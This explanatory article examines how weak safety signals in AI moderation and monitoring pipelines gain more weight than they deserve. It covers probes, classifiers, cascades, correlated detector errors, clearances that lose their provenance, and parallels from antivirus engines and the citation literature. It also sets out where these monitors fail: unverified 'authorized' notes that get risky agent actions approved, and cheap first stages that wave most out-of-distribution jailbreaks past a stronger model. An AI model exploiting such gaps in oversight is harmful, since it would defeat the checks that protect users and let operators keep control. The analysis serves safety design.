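# How weak safety signals gain unearned authority in multi-stage AI pipelines

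## What safety signals are and how AI pipelines act on them

A safety pipeline is the chain of checks that a company runs around an AI model to stop people from using it to cause serious harm, such as by building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Some pipelines also check for signs that a user may hurt themselves or somebody else. Typically, cheap software screens all the traffic, larger AI models examine part of it, and people examine a very small part. When the AI works as an agent that carries out tasks with files, email or money, similar checks determine which actions it may take.

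A *safety signal* is any output that an AI pipeline treats as evidence of danger or of safety, such as a yes-or-no mark, a number, a label, or a written judgment. A *stage* is a component that receives input and passes on output, and a *handoff* is the passing of a signal from one stage to the next. Signals often start out tentative. A match on a suspicious word, for example, is little more than a reason to look more closely. Yet by the end of the pipeline the same match may have led to a closed account or a police report, although nobody learned anything new about the case in between. An unchecked note that an action is "authorized" can gain authority in the same way and allow the action to go ahead.

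### One request through five stages

Suppose a patient has eaten castor beans, which contain the poison ricin, and a nurse asks a chatbot how fast ricin acts and which symptoms come first. The example is imaginary, but each stage of its pipeline has counterparts in real systems.

The message first reaches a keyword filter, which compares the text with a list of words and patterns that includes "ricin". The filter passes on only the fact of a match, dropping details such as the patient and the beans. The operator decides whether a match leads to a log entry, a closer look or an outright block. Filters of this kind produce fairly predictable false positives. The pattern-based detector in *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), built to spot attacks spread over several messages, wrongly flagged role-play, fiction with authority figures and ordinary talk about what AI can do.

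The next stage is an activation probe. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every step. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes these as normally "used, then discarded". A probe is a small classifier that turns them into a single score before they are discarded. This takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. A later stage that sees only the score can't tell whether the name of the poison or the question about timing raised it.

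If the score is high enough, the pipeline can send the case to a more accurate detector that uses more compute. Engineers call this arrangement a *cascade*. Sending a case on for more examination, called *escalation*, does not decide the case. Anthropic escalates every exchange its probe flags, so the probe can raise many false alarms without users meeting refusals. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, studied a cascade with two cut-offs. Requests with low scores pass, requests with scores in the middle go to a language model, and the probe's score alone decides requests above the upper cut-off. Two similar probes can therefore have quite different powers, depending on what the designers attach to them.

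In the nurse's case, the score falls in the middle range, so the exchange goes to a classifier, a language model that judges whether an exchange is harmful. The classifier receives the question and the draft answer together, which is more evidence than any earlier stage had. Suppose it returns the label "toxicology" with a score of 0.62. It does not pass on any evidence that favored "clinical care" instead. *X-LocVul* (2026) found the same pattern in a pipeline that looks for security flaws in computer code, where the interfaces passed on the chosen label or line more readily than the uncertainty around it.

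The router receives the label but does not need to receive the text. It can let the answer through, block it, or use a *fallback*, which means answering with a less capable model instead of refusing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a fallback for Fable 5, one of the company's strongest models. Everyday health questions now trigger it far less often, but toxicology still does, so a clinical question about ricin might trigger it. For another model, Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the user gets a notice and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The checks for Opus 5.5 also cover files, search results and stored memory, so a poison-control leaflet that the nurse uploaded could trigger them.

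A few cases reach a human reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company's reviewers assess flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and patterns over time, because automated systems can detect signs of concern but miss intent or nuance. The reviewers can dismiss a case, escalate it or find a violation that leads to a ban. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others.

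A reviewer would probably close the nurse's case in seconds after reading the whole conversation, but could not do so from a line reading "toxicology, high risk, four flags this week." Storage rules can leave a reviewer with only that kind of record. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers consumer accounts, the company keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. In the fifth year, the score may remain without the conversation needed to check it.

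### How much a flag tells

OpenAI's *Moderation*, the manual for a tool that classifies text and images, shows the tool's output for one frame of a war film. The tool gave the frame a *score* of 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, on a scale from 0 to 1. It marked the first category as violated and the second as not. Such a yes-or-no mark is a *flag*, and it usually comes from comparing a score with a *threshold*, a cut-off that someone chose. Any stage that receives only the flag can't tell whether the score was just above the threshold or far above it.

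The film frame does show violence, so the flag is correct, but it is no reason to think that the person who uploaded the image is violent. OpenAI asks developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic blocking decisions.

How often a flag is right depends heavily on how rare real harm is. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are harmful. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags. For someone who receives a flag, the figure that matters is the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged cases that are actually harmful.

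Even a filter with a low false positive rate can be wrong about most of what it flags if attacks are rare. *Peak + Accumulation* reports a detector that caught 534 of 588 attack conversations and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 1.2 percent. Its positive predictive value, the share of its 655 flags that were correct, was 81.5 percent, but more than one in twenty of the test conversations were attacks. Suppose a filter with the same error rates screened 10,000 questions about poisons, 10 from people who meant harm and the rest from people such as nurses, students, novelists and worried parents. It would catch about 9 of the 10 harmful questions and flag about 120 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 7 percent of its flags would be correct.

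The filter was the same in both counts. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports a similar drop for language models that look for invented scientific references. If 2 percent of references are fake, roughly 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 are false alarms.

People may also read a score of 0.86 as an 86 percent chance of harm. That reading is safe only if the detector has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 86 in 100 cases with a score near 0.86 turn out to be harmful. An accurate detector can still be poorly calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two language models built to detect harmful content, ranked among the strongest classifiers, yet their confidence estimates were less reliable than those of a competitor. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard model that reasons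 in writing before its verdict and found that 99.8 percent of its scores were practically zero or one. A score of 0.99 from such a guard gives a later stage little more information than a yes-or-no flag. Even a detector that is well calibrated on a test set where half the cases are harmful will not necessarily be well calibrated on traffic where harm is rare.

### Evidentiary standing and authority

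A signal's *evidentiary standing* is how strongly it supports the claim it is used for, given its error rates, its source and what anyone has checked. Its *authority* is the consequence the pipeline attaches to it. A signal's authority is unearned when it is greater than its evidentiary standing justifies.

A signal has standing only for a particular claim and a particular use. The flag on the war film has high standing for "this image shows violence" and almost none for "this user is dangerous". In *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) survey how signs of doubt move through AI systems. They treat a signal's subject and its use as separate properties, either of which can change at a handoff while the signal stays the same. They argue that a signal used to rank cases for inspection only needs to put them in a useful order, while one that directly controls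 what happens next needs a stable threshold. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) applies a similar idea to each stage, examining whether the evidence that reaches it can support the job assigned to it.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025), for example, tested probes that look for conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. The best probe caught 43 percent of these conversations at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The paper concludes that this is too weak for a monitor whose mistakes directly affect users, but that a probe with a much looser threshold could work well as a first filter, where a mistake only leads to some extra computation.

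Safety signals vary in how much authority they have. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, lists consequences that include a delay while further checks run, an error message with a warning email, loss of access to a model for a whole organization, and a block on an individual user. OpenAI reserves the user block for high-confidence violations and currently cannot lift it. Some consequences are invisible to the user. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a flag is one of the few things that let an Anthropic employee read a stored conversation from a business customer using its most capable models. A flag can also exempt the conversation from deletion after 30 days.

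A signal gains unearned authority when its consequences grow without new evidence. New evidence can come from re-examining the original conversation, from an outside fact, or from a detector that makes different mistakes from the previous one. Rewording the same signal more briefly or confidently adds no evidence, and neither does the fact that an earlier stage passed it on.

The escalation from the probe to the classifier model passes the test, since the classifier examines the whole exchange and the nurse loses only a second or two. Repeated flags are harder to judge. OpenAI explains in a help article that many recent requests its systems flag as potentially risky can lead to temporary checks on every request from the account, including those unrelated to biology or hacking. A run of flags can be evidence of a pattern, but if the nurse works in a poison unit, ten flags may all reflect a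 single fact, her job.

A flag has unearned authority when the pipeline gives it more weight than it deserves, whether or not the flag is correct. The nurse's flag is a false alarm, but if it leads only to a second look, the pipeline has given it about the weight it deserves. A police report based on a keyword match alone would be unjustified even if it named one of the 10 people who do mean harm.

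Acting on weak evidence can also be the right decision when a miss would do far more harm than a false alarm. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and accepted the many false positives it expected because misuse could be catastrophic. After loosening the classifier in August 2026, it kept what it calls a safety margin, a band of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are very likely harmless. The width of the margin is debatable, but the people who set it knew how weak the signal was, and a weaker model usually answers the blocked requests.

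Once the flag leaves that setting, a reviewer, an employer or another program may find "blocked by biology classifier" in the nurse's record and take it as a sign that she was after a weapon. The classifier is designed to catch harmless requests too, and anyone who doesn't know this will overrate the flag. OpenAI's help article guards against the same mistake by saying that a safety notice does not by itself mean that the company has found a violation.

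### Alarms and clearances

The signals so far have been *alarms*, which indicate danger. A *clearance*, such as "approved", "verified user" or a low score, indicates safety and can gain authority in the same way. Suppose the chatbot's memory stores "user states she is a nurse, not verified". A summarizing model shortens this to "user is a nurse", and a later stage relaxes its limits for medical staff. This user is in fact a nurse, but the next person to make the claim may not be, and the shortened note would look the same.

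The claim lost its *provenance*, the record of where it came from and what anyone had verified about it. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) measured how such a loss can affect AI models that approve or refuse the actions of other AI systems. The models read notes claiming that a risky action was authorized. Qwen2.5-14B approved 9 percent of the actions when the claim was marked as unverified and 98 percent when the mark was missing, practically the same as when the note called the authorization verified.

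A pipeline can clear content that no stage has explicitly approved. In the two-threshold cascade of Kramár and colleagues, a request with a low probe score is not examined by a stronger model, so the absence of an alarm acts as approval. OpenAI's moderation tool checks for harassment only in text, so when a developer submits only an image, it returns a harassment score of 0 even though it hasn't examined the image for harassment. A separate field in the output lists the kinds of input behind each score, but if a stage forwards only the scores, the image appears to have been checked and found safe.

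One remedy is to limit a clearance to a stated scope. OpenAI does this for approved security researchers, whose permission to use a less restricted model applies only to the named person or service, workspace, model and product. Unearned clearances may well be harder to notice than unearned refusals, because a nurse who is refused can complain, while someone let through by an unchecked "approved" has reason to keep quiet.

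Evidence on how often weak safety signals gain unearned authority, and why, comes from several fields. Probability theory limits what a flag can mean after several stages, and conceptual work describes how a tentative signal comes to be treated as fact. Experiments on language-model pipelines can isolate a single cause, such as a lost caveat, though under artificial conditions. Measurements of deployed guardrails, mostly from the companies that run them, give real error rates. Hospitals and other workplaces have long experience with people who face too many alarms. Intelligence agencies have tried for decades to keep degrees of confidence attached to their judgments, with some well-documented failures. Reports of wrongful arrests and refused services show how serious the consequences can be, but they cannot establish how common such cases are.

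## The arithmetic of a flag passed through several stages

A second detector can turn a weak flag into fairly strong evidence, or it can add nothing while appearing to confirm the flag. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, lets us tell these cases apart. It is easiest to use with odds. A 20 percent chance of harm, for example, equals odds of 1 to 4, or one harmful case for every four harmless ones.

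Let H stand for "this exchange is harmful" and F for "the detector flagged it", and read the vertical bar as "given". After a flag, the probabilities of harm and of no harm are:

P(H | F) = P(F | H) × P(H) / P(F)

P(not H | F) = P(F | not H) × P(not H) / P(F)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(F), the share of all exchanges that the detector flags, and leaves the odds form of the rule:

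odds of harm after the flag = odds of harm before the flag × P(F | H) / P(F | not H)

The last fraction is the detector's *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely it is to flag a harmful case than a harmless one. The top is the detector's *sensitivity*, the share of harmful cases it flags, and the bottom is its false positive rate.

### One flag, then two

Suppose a chatbot service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Before any flag, the odds of harm are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. The first detector catches 95 percent of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio is 19. A flag raises the odds to 19 to 9,999, about 1 to 526. The detector flags 95 harmful exchanges and 49,995 harmless ones, so only about 0.19 percent of its flags are correct.

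A second detector then examines the 50,090 flagged exchanges. It flags 90 percent of harmful exchanges and 1 percent of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 90. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first detector, the two ratios multiply to 1,710, and the odds that an exchange flagged twice is harmful are 1,710 to 9,999. About 86 harmful exchanges and 500 harmless ones remain, so about 15 percent of the double flags are correct. The multiplication is valid only under *conditional independence*, which means that within both the harmful and the harmless exchanges, a flag from the first detector must not make a flag from the second more likely.

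Now suppose the second stage repeats the first stage's label without looking at the exchange. It flags every case that reaches it, harmful or not, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the share of flags that are correct stays at 0.19 percent. But the log shows two detectors in agreement. A reader who assumes they are independent and have the error rates above will estimate the chance of harm at 15 percent, nearly 80 times too high.

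*Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to red-teaming, in which testers attack an AI model to find its weaknesses. Simple scorers look for typical phrases in the model's reply and can mistake a refusal that quotes the harmful request for a successful attack. In the paper's example, a scorer flags 90 percent of successful attacks and 30 percent of harmless replies. If 5 percent of attacks succeed, only 14 percent of the flagged replies are real successes. Suppose an independent judge then checks the flagged replies, and confirms 85 percent of the real successes and 10 percent of the harmless replies. Of the replies it confirms, 57 percent are real successes. If the judge is the same model as the scorer with a different prompt, it tends to fail on the same inputs, so the second check adds delay but little new evidence.

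### When detectors share some of their mistakes

Most pairs of detectors make partly correlated errors. They may have been trained on the same data, or the same cases may be hard for both to classify. Both could wrongly flag the nurse's question about ricin, for example. Developers often measure a second stage's false positive rate on ordinary traffic, but in the pipeline, the only harmless cases that reach that stage are those the first stage wrongly flagged.

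*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes how, when the results of two medical tests depend on each other, the second test's error rates vary with the first test's result. The ratio to multiply by is therefore the second stage's sensitivity divided by its false positive rate, both calculated only from cases that the first stage flagged.

A simple model covers the ground between independence and copying. Let the second stage repeat the first stage's flag in a share *s* of the cases it receives, and judge independently in the rest. If its own sensitivity is Se₂ and its own false positive rate is F₂, then

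likelihood ratio of the second stage = [s + (1 − s) × Se₂] / [s + (1 − s) × F₂]

| Share of cases in which the second stage repeats the first | Its likelihood ratio | True share of double flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 14.6% |
| 1% | 45 | 7.9% |
| 10% | 8.3 | 1.6% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.36% |
| 100% | 1 | 0.19% |

Repeating the first stage's flag in one case out of ten cuts precision by almost nine-tenths. The independent detector was valuable because it removed 99 percent of the false alarms, leaving about 500. Repeating 1 percent of the first stage's 49,995 false alarms adds almost 500 back.

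Detectors that never read each other's output need a slightly different formula, which medical and veterinary statisticians use for pairs of tests. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an intestinal disease in sheep, adds a covariance to each product. The covariance is the amount by which the two tests fire together more often than independent tests would. With c for the covariance among harmful cases and d for the one among harmless cases, the likelihood ratio of a double flag becomes

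(Se₁ × Se₂ + c) / (F₁ × F₂ + d)

The detectors' error rates limit how large c and d can be, since two detectors can't fire together more often than the less active one fires. In the example, d can't exceed 0.0095, but that is 19 times the product it is added to, F₁ × F₂, which is 0.0005.

If both covariances are at a tenth of their maximum, the share of double flags that are correct falls from 14.6 to 5.6 percent, even though the correlation between the detectors on harmless cases is only about 0.04. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses covariances at half their maximum to represent moderate dependence. In the example, that would reduce the share to 1.6 percent.

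Measurements on AI guardrails are scarce, but in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared the errors of two classifiers that detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety rules. One classifier counted words and word fragments, and the other was a small neural language model. Only 23 percent of their errors overlapped, and the researchers concluded that the two fail on largely different inputs. Each classifier was wrong on about 4 percent of the prompts, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on roughly 0.16 percent of prompts, and about 2 percent of their errors would overlap. The measured overlap is far below the 100 percent expected if one classifier copied the other, but it is around ten times what independence predicts.

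### Requiring both flags or accepting either

So far, a case has counted as flagged only if both detectors fired, which engineers call an AND rule. Under an OR rule, one flag is enough. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives the medical names for these rules, "believe the negative" for AND and "believe the positive" for OR.

For independent detectors, the AND rule multiplies the sensitivities and multiplies the false positive rates, so both fall. The OR rule multiplies the miss rates instead. In the example, the first detector misses 5 percent of harmful exchanges and the second misses 10 percent, so together they miss 0.5 percent. Their combined false positive rate is 5.95 percent, higher than that of either detector alone.

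| Rule | Harmful exchanges caught, of 100 | Harmless exchanges flagged | True share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| Second detector alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.89% |
| Both, independent errors | 85.5 | 500 | 14.6% |
| Either, independent errors | 99.5 | 59,494 | 0.17% |
| Both, greatest possible overlap | 90 | 9,999 | 0.89% |
| Either, greatest possible overlap | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% |

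In the last two rows, the first detector flags everything the second flags, so requiring both is the same as using the second alone, and accepting either is the same as using the first. *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) describes the general pattern. An AND rule removes fewer false alarms than independence would predict when the tests tend to make the same ones, and an OR rule catches fewer cases than independence would predict when the tests tend to miss the same ones.

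*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) shows that running two detectors one after the other gives the same accuracy as running both on everything. It also takes fewer checks. In the example, an AND cascade needs 1,050,090 checks instead of two million. This reduction is a large part of the appeal of cascades such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, which pairs a low-compute probe with a stronger classifier.

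However, the stronger classifier can't catch a harmful exchange that the first one let through. Majhi and colleagues studied such a pipeline, which sent a prompt to a neural model only if a word-based classifier was unsure about it. On attacks from sources absent from its training data, the word-based classifier confidently scored 2,307 of 3,196 attacks (72 percent) as harmless, so the neural model never received them. Used on its own, the neural model caught 97.5 percent of the attacks in that test.

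An AND rule for alarms is also an OR rule for clearances, because an exchange gets through if either detector fails to flag it. Adding a stage to such a chain makes each surviving alarm more credible but gives harmful content another way through. Designers who want a second detector to confirm every block may want to know how often it will wrongly clear harmful content.

### What a threshold discards

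When a detector produces a score, each value of the score has, in effect, its own likelihood ratio. Turning the score into a flag leaves only two ratios, one for scores above the threshold and one for scores below it.

Suppose that 60 of the first detector's 95 true flags have very high scores, along with 1,995 of its false ones. The other 35 true flags and 48,000 false ones barely cleared the threshold. About 1 in 34 exchanges in the high-scoring group is harmful, against about 1 in 1,370 in the low-scoring group. A later stage that receives only the flag has to assign every exchange the same 1 in 527 chance of being harmful. That overestimates the risk for the low-scoring exchanges and underestimates it for the high-scoring ones, and the stage can't separate the two groups without the scores or the exchanges themselves.

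The threshold also discards information about the scores below it. Two independent scores just below the threshold can together be stronger evidence of harm than one score just above it, but the pipeline records both as "no flag".

A theorem called the *data processing inequality* implies that if a stage sees only what an earlier stage passed on, processing that material cannot increase the information it has about the original case. This applies to summarizing, rewording, averaging and reasoning at length, and to asking a more capable model to assess the flag, as long as the model gets only the flag. Such steps can make information easier to use, and a model that knows the base rate may interpret a flag more sensibly than one that doesn't. But if the stated chance of harm rises between flag and summary without new evidence, the increase is unfounded. Intelligence analysts call a related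 error layering, in which a new estimate is based on an earlier one without carrying over its uncertainty.

### When blocking pays

Whether a weak flag justifies a block depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let C_fp be the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless exchange, C_fn the cost of missing a harmful one, and p the probability of harm. Blocking does damage only if the exchange is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. Letting the exchange through has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Blocking is cheaper when p × C_fn is greater than (1 − p) × C_fp, which rearranges to

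p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

Equivalently, blocking is worthwhile only when the odds of harm exceed C_fp / C_fn. After the first detector's flag, the odds are about 1 to 526, so blocking on that flag alone is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 526 times as bad as a wrong block. After an independent second flag, a factor of about 6 is enough. If the second stage only repeated the first, the factor is still about 526. An operator who considers a miss as bad as 100 wrong blocks should therefore block after two independent flags, but not when the second flag repeats the first, even though the logs look the same in both cases.

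For biological weapons, a figure of 526 may be easy to justify. If one harmful answer in many could contribute to an epidemic, this rule makes it easy to defend Anthropic's decision to launch Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked. But C_fn has to be an average over all harmful exchanges, including those that would have caused no harm, and nobody knows that average with any precision.

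The second detector can make the outcome worse when a missed harmful exchange does enough damage. In the example, it clears 49,495 harmless exchanges but also 9.5 harmful ones, about one for every 5,210 harmless ones. If a miss does more harm than 5,210 wrong blocks, the operator does better to block everything the first detector flags. Fanshawe and colleagues report that in medicine, too, an additional test can make the whole sequence perform worse for some combinations of error rates, costs and dependence.

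Under the same rule, a signal can justify a mild consequence but not a severe one. If a miss again does as much damage as 100 wrong refusals, refusing an answer requires a probability of harm of about 1 percent, and the double flag's 15 percent easily exceeds that. Now suppose a mistaken police report does as much damage as 1,000 wrong refusals, and a report would avert the same harm as a refusal. The required probability is then 1,000/1,100, or 91 percent, which is far above 15 percent.

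All of this assumes that a block prevents the harm. If half of the people it stops find the same answer elsewhere, each correct block is worth half as much, and the factor of 526 doubles. Escalation has so little downside that even a flag that is true 0.19 percent of the time can justify it.

### False corroboration among antivirus engines

In one well-documented case, antivirus detectors seemed to confirm one another. VirusTotal is a website that runs an uploaded file through dozens of antivirus engines and lists their verdicts. In 2010, the Russian security company Kaspersky created 20 harmless files, added a fake detection for 10 of them to its own product, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times. According to Securelist's *On the way to better testing*, the company's own account of the test, after ten days other vendors were flagging all 10 marked files, and up to 14 vendors were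 flagging the same file. A German computer magazine had tried this earlier with a single clean file, and some months later more than 20 scanners detected it.

Because the files were clean, every additional detection was an error. This makes the test more informative than most evidence of agreement, since good engines also agree about real malware without copying. Suppose each of the 14 other vendors' verdicts had a likelihood ratio of only 3. Independent verdicts would multiply the odds of malware by almost 4.8 million, while verdicts all copied from Kaspersky would add nothing to its single fake detection.

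The test was small, and Kaspersky wanted to make a point with it. The company concedes that aggressive heuristics (rules of thumb that flag anything suspicious-looking) probably caused some of the detections. It reports results only for the 10 marked files, so it gives no rate of spontaneous false alarms for comparison. It also admits that others could find cases in which its own product had followed other vendors' detections.

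Kaspersky blamed the copying on the way magazines tested antivirus products. Testers with hundreds of thousands of files could not examine each one, so they classified many of them partly by what other scanners had detected. A vendor that correctly left a clean file alone could then lose points for missing it, because the testers had accepted the other vendors' shared mistake as correct.

In 2015, Reuters reported allegations by former employees that Kaspersky had secretly exploited this weakness by planting doctored files to make rivals flag harmless ones. Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied it and described the 2010 test as a one-time experiment that it had made public. The company said it had been a victim itself in 2012, when an unknown party led its software to classify files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam as malicious.

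Later studies found that scanners' verdicts can be dependent even when no scanner copies another. *MalDICT* (2023), a paper on malware datasets, identified 11 antivirus products that used BitDefender's engine to varying degrees, and others that shared an owner. *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports* (2022) examined scanners for malicious web addresses and found groups whose labels were highly correlated. According to the study, this correlation can weaken rules that count how many scanners fired and can bias majority votes.

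*ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that combines the engines' labels to name malware families, counts related products as a single vote when they give the same label. This is safer than counting 11 votes, but it is still approximate because many BitDefender licensees add their own detection methods. Their combined verdict is probably worth more than one vote and much less than 11.

### Numbers that only measurement can supply

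Calculating the chance that a flag is true requires data on the detectors' error rates and on how the detectors depend on each other. Analysts often lack data on dependence, so they assume independence. Böttcher and colleagues note that this assumption simplifies the mathematics and that makers of medical tests don't usually report how their products' results depend on those of other tests. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* describes the assumption as tenable only for tests based on different biology, such as an inspection of tissue for visible damage and a search for genetic material. Two classifiers that read the same words are much less distinct than those tests, so the assumption is much harder to justify for them.

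A pipeline's logs alone can't show whether the second detector corroborates the first or mostly echoes it. Even if both detectors examine every exchange, the logs give only four counts: both fired, only the first, only the second, or neither. Once the total is known, any three of these counts determine the fourth. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* counts seven unknowns: the base rate, two sensitivities, two specificities (which give the false positive rates) and two covariances. Many combinations of these values fit the same log, including some with corroboration and some with mostly echoing.

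Someone therefore has to check which exchanges in a sample are actually harmful, and when harm is rare, it takes a lot of checking to find enough harmful ones. A random sample of 10,000 exchanges from the example would contain about one. Shared error on harmless exchanges is easier to detect. Suppose the second detector fires on 1 percent of ordinary traffic but on 11 percent of the first detector's flags. If only about 0.2 percent of those flags are true, nearly all of the gap must come from shared error.

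Even careful measurements may not carry over to new traffic. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, trained probes to recognize unsafe requests about images and then tested them on other benchmarks. They measured how often a probe gives a randomly chosen unsafe request a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. The transferred probes scored between 0.48 and 0.67, where guessing would score 0.5. A new threshold can't repair a score that no longer ranks unsafe requests above safe ones, and if the score has become unrelated to harm, its likelihood ratio is 1 at every threshold.

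## Accounts of how a tentative signal comes to be treated as fact

Bayes' rule gives the weight that a repeated flag deserves, but it doesn't explain why people and programs so often give it more. Long before AI pipelines existed, two organization theorists and a neurologist described how this happens. Several groups of AI researchers did the same in 2026, mostly through argument, with little measurement.

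### Conclusions that travel without their evidence

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term *uncertainty absorption* for what happens when someone draws inferences from evidence and passes on the inferences instead of the evidence. Suppose a sales office interviews a few hundred customers and tells the factory to expect orders for 40,000 units. The factory manager can doubt the figure but can seldom check it, so whether to accept it depends on how much the manager trusts the sales office. March and Simon saw that this gives a good deal of influence to whoever is closest to the evidence.

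The classifier in the nurse's case plays the same role as the sales office. It processes her question and the draft answer, then passes the router only "toxicology, 0.62". Absorbing uncertainty like this is often sensible, because a factory manager has no time for hundreds of interviews and a router that reread every exchange would be a second classifier. It becomes a problem when the next person plans around the estimate of 40,000 as if it were a count of actual orders.

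People may have honest reasons for leaving out their doubts. According to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology, some experts feel that stating their uncertainty conveys more precision than the evidence warrants. The people they advise then have to guess how strong the advice is.

### How a hypothesis about a muscle disease became a fact

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one claim through the research literature on inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibers produce beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures those fibers. Greenberg searched 766 papers and found 242 that discussed this claim. From these papers and the 675 citations they offered in support, Greenberg built a network that showed who had relied on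 whom. A colleague checked the extracted text and citations for 17 percent of the papers, including every paper with original data.

Four papers with original data supported the claim, all from the same laboratory. Six others weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six came from independent laboratories and covered 35 patients. The researchers found no affected fibers in 28 patients and no more than five in any of the other seven, though a typical biopsy section contains thousands. The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the citations to these ten papers. Two of the six critical papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, so the neglect seems to have had more to do with the results than with who reported them.

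Support then grew largely through papers that had no data on the question. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations rose sevenfold to 636, while critical ones reached 21. Greenberg also counted citation paths, or chains of citations linking papers, and found that 95 percent ran through four review articles by one research group. The number of supportive paths rose 777-fold, but this overstates the growth in belief because each new citation of a review adds a path for every one that already runs through it.

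Some authors also changed the claim as they passed it on. One early paper had suggested that certain amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg found 37 citations for this claim, but nine were to papers that made no statement about timing. In another case, three papers cited a study as confirming the main claim, although it had found no amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibers in the other two.

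Researchers also used the stronger wording in grant proposals. Greenberg requested 27 proposals from the US National Institutes of Health and received nine. Eight of the nine cited the evidence selectively or presented unsupported claims as established, sometimes to justify the funding.

Greenberg studied a single claim in his own specialty, and he chose the claim and interpreted the statements about it himself. The study can't show how common such histories are, and it did not test whether the claim is true. But it documents each handoff, which is rare. Access to the evidence did not solve the problem in this case, though March and Simon's account could suggest that it would. Researchers in Greenberg's network could find the critical papers in the same database as the supportive ones, but most did not cite them.

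*Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* describes a related habit, in which authors learn about an original paper from a later one but cite only the original. Readers will probably assume that the authors have read the original. They could make the same mistake with a human reviewer's note that links to the full conversation, since the link doesn't prove that the reviewer opened it.

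### The same score in a new role

The hypothesis about amyloid changed its wording on the way to becoming a fact. A numerical score can take on a new meaning with every digit intact. Xia and colleagues describe this by attaching to each signal the information needed to interpret it:

u = ⟨s, o, d, r, (a, c)⟩

Here s is the signal, such as a score. The object o is what people or programs take the signal to be about, and the decision role d is what they use it for. The location r is where the signal is available for use. The attribution a identifies whose uncertainty the signal is supposed to express, and the consumer c is the person or component that acts on the signal.

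A signal's decision role can be *diagnosis* (ranking or inspecting cases) or *runtime control* (determining what the system does next). A signal can also be used to adjust future runs, inform people, or support governance decisions such as a product release.

Suppose the operator of the nurse's chatbot first uses the classifier's scores to sort each day's exchanges so that analysts can inspect the most suspicious ones. Later, an engineer who needs a rule for switching to the weaker model finds the scores in the log and sets the router to switch at 0.60. Later still, the nurse's score appears in her account record.

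| | Sorting for inspection | Switching models | Account record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Object | This exchange | This exchange | The user |
| Decision role | Diagnosis | Runtime control | Informing people |
| Place of use | System log | System log | Reviewer's screen |
| Attribution | The classifier | The classifier | The company's safety system |
| Consumer | Sorting program | Router | Human reviewer |

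When the router takes over the score, only the score's role and consumer change, but it now needs a stable threshold as well as a useful ranking. If an update to the classifier adds 0.05 to every score, the analysts get the same list as before. The router, however, starts switching models for exchanges that would previously have scored between 0.55 and 0.60, although nobody has learned anything new about them. Xia and colleagues call it *role mismatch* when someone reuses a diagnostic signal as a gate without establishing that it can support that use, and *object drift* when a signal about one thing, such as an exchange, becomes a signal about another, such as a person.

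Such a change is not always a mistake. In Xia and colleagues' worked example, an office assistant drafts an answer about buying a laptop for a contractor but has weak support for it. The assistant warns the employee that the policies it found seem incomplete. The object has changed from the draft to the missing information, which is what the employee needs to know about.

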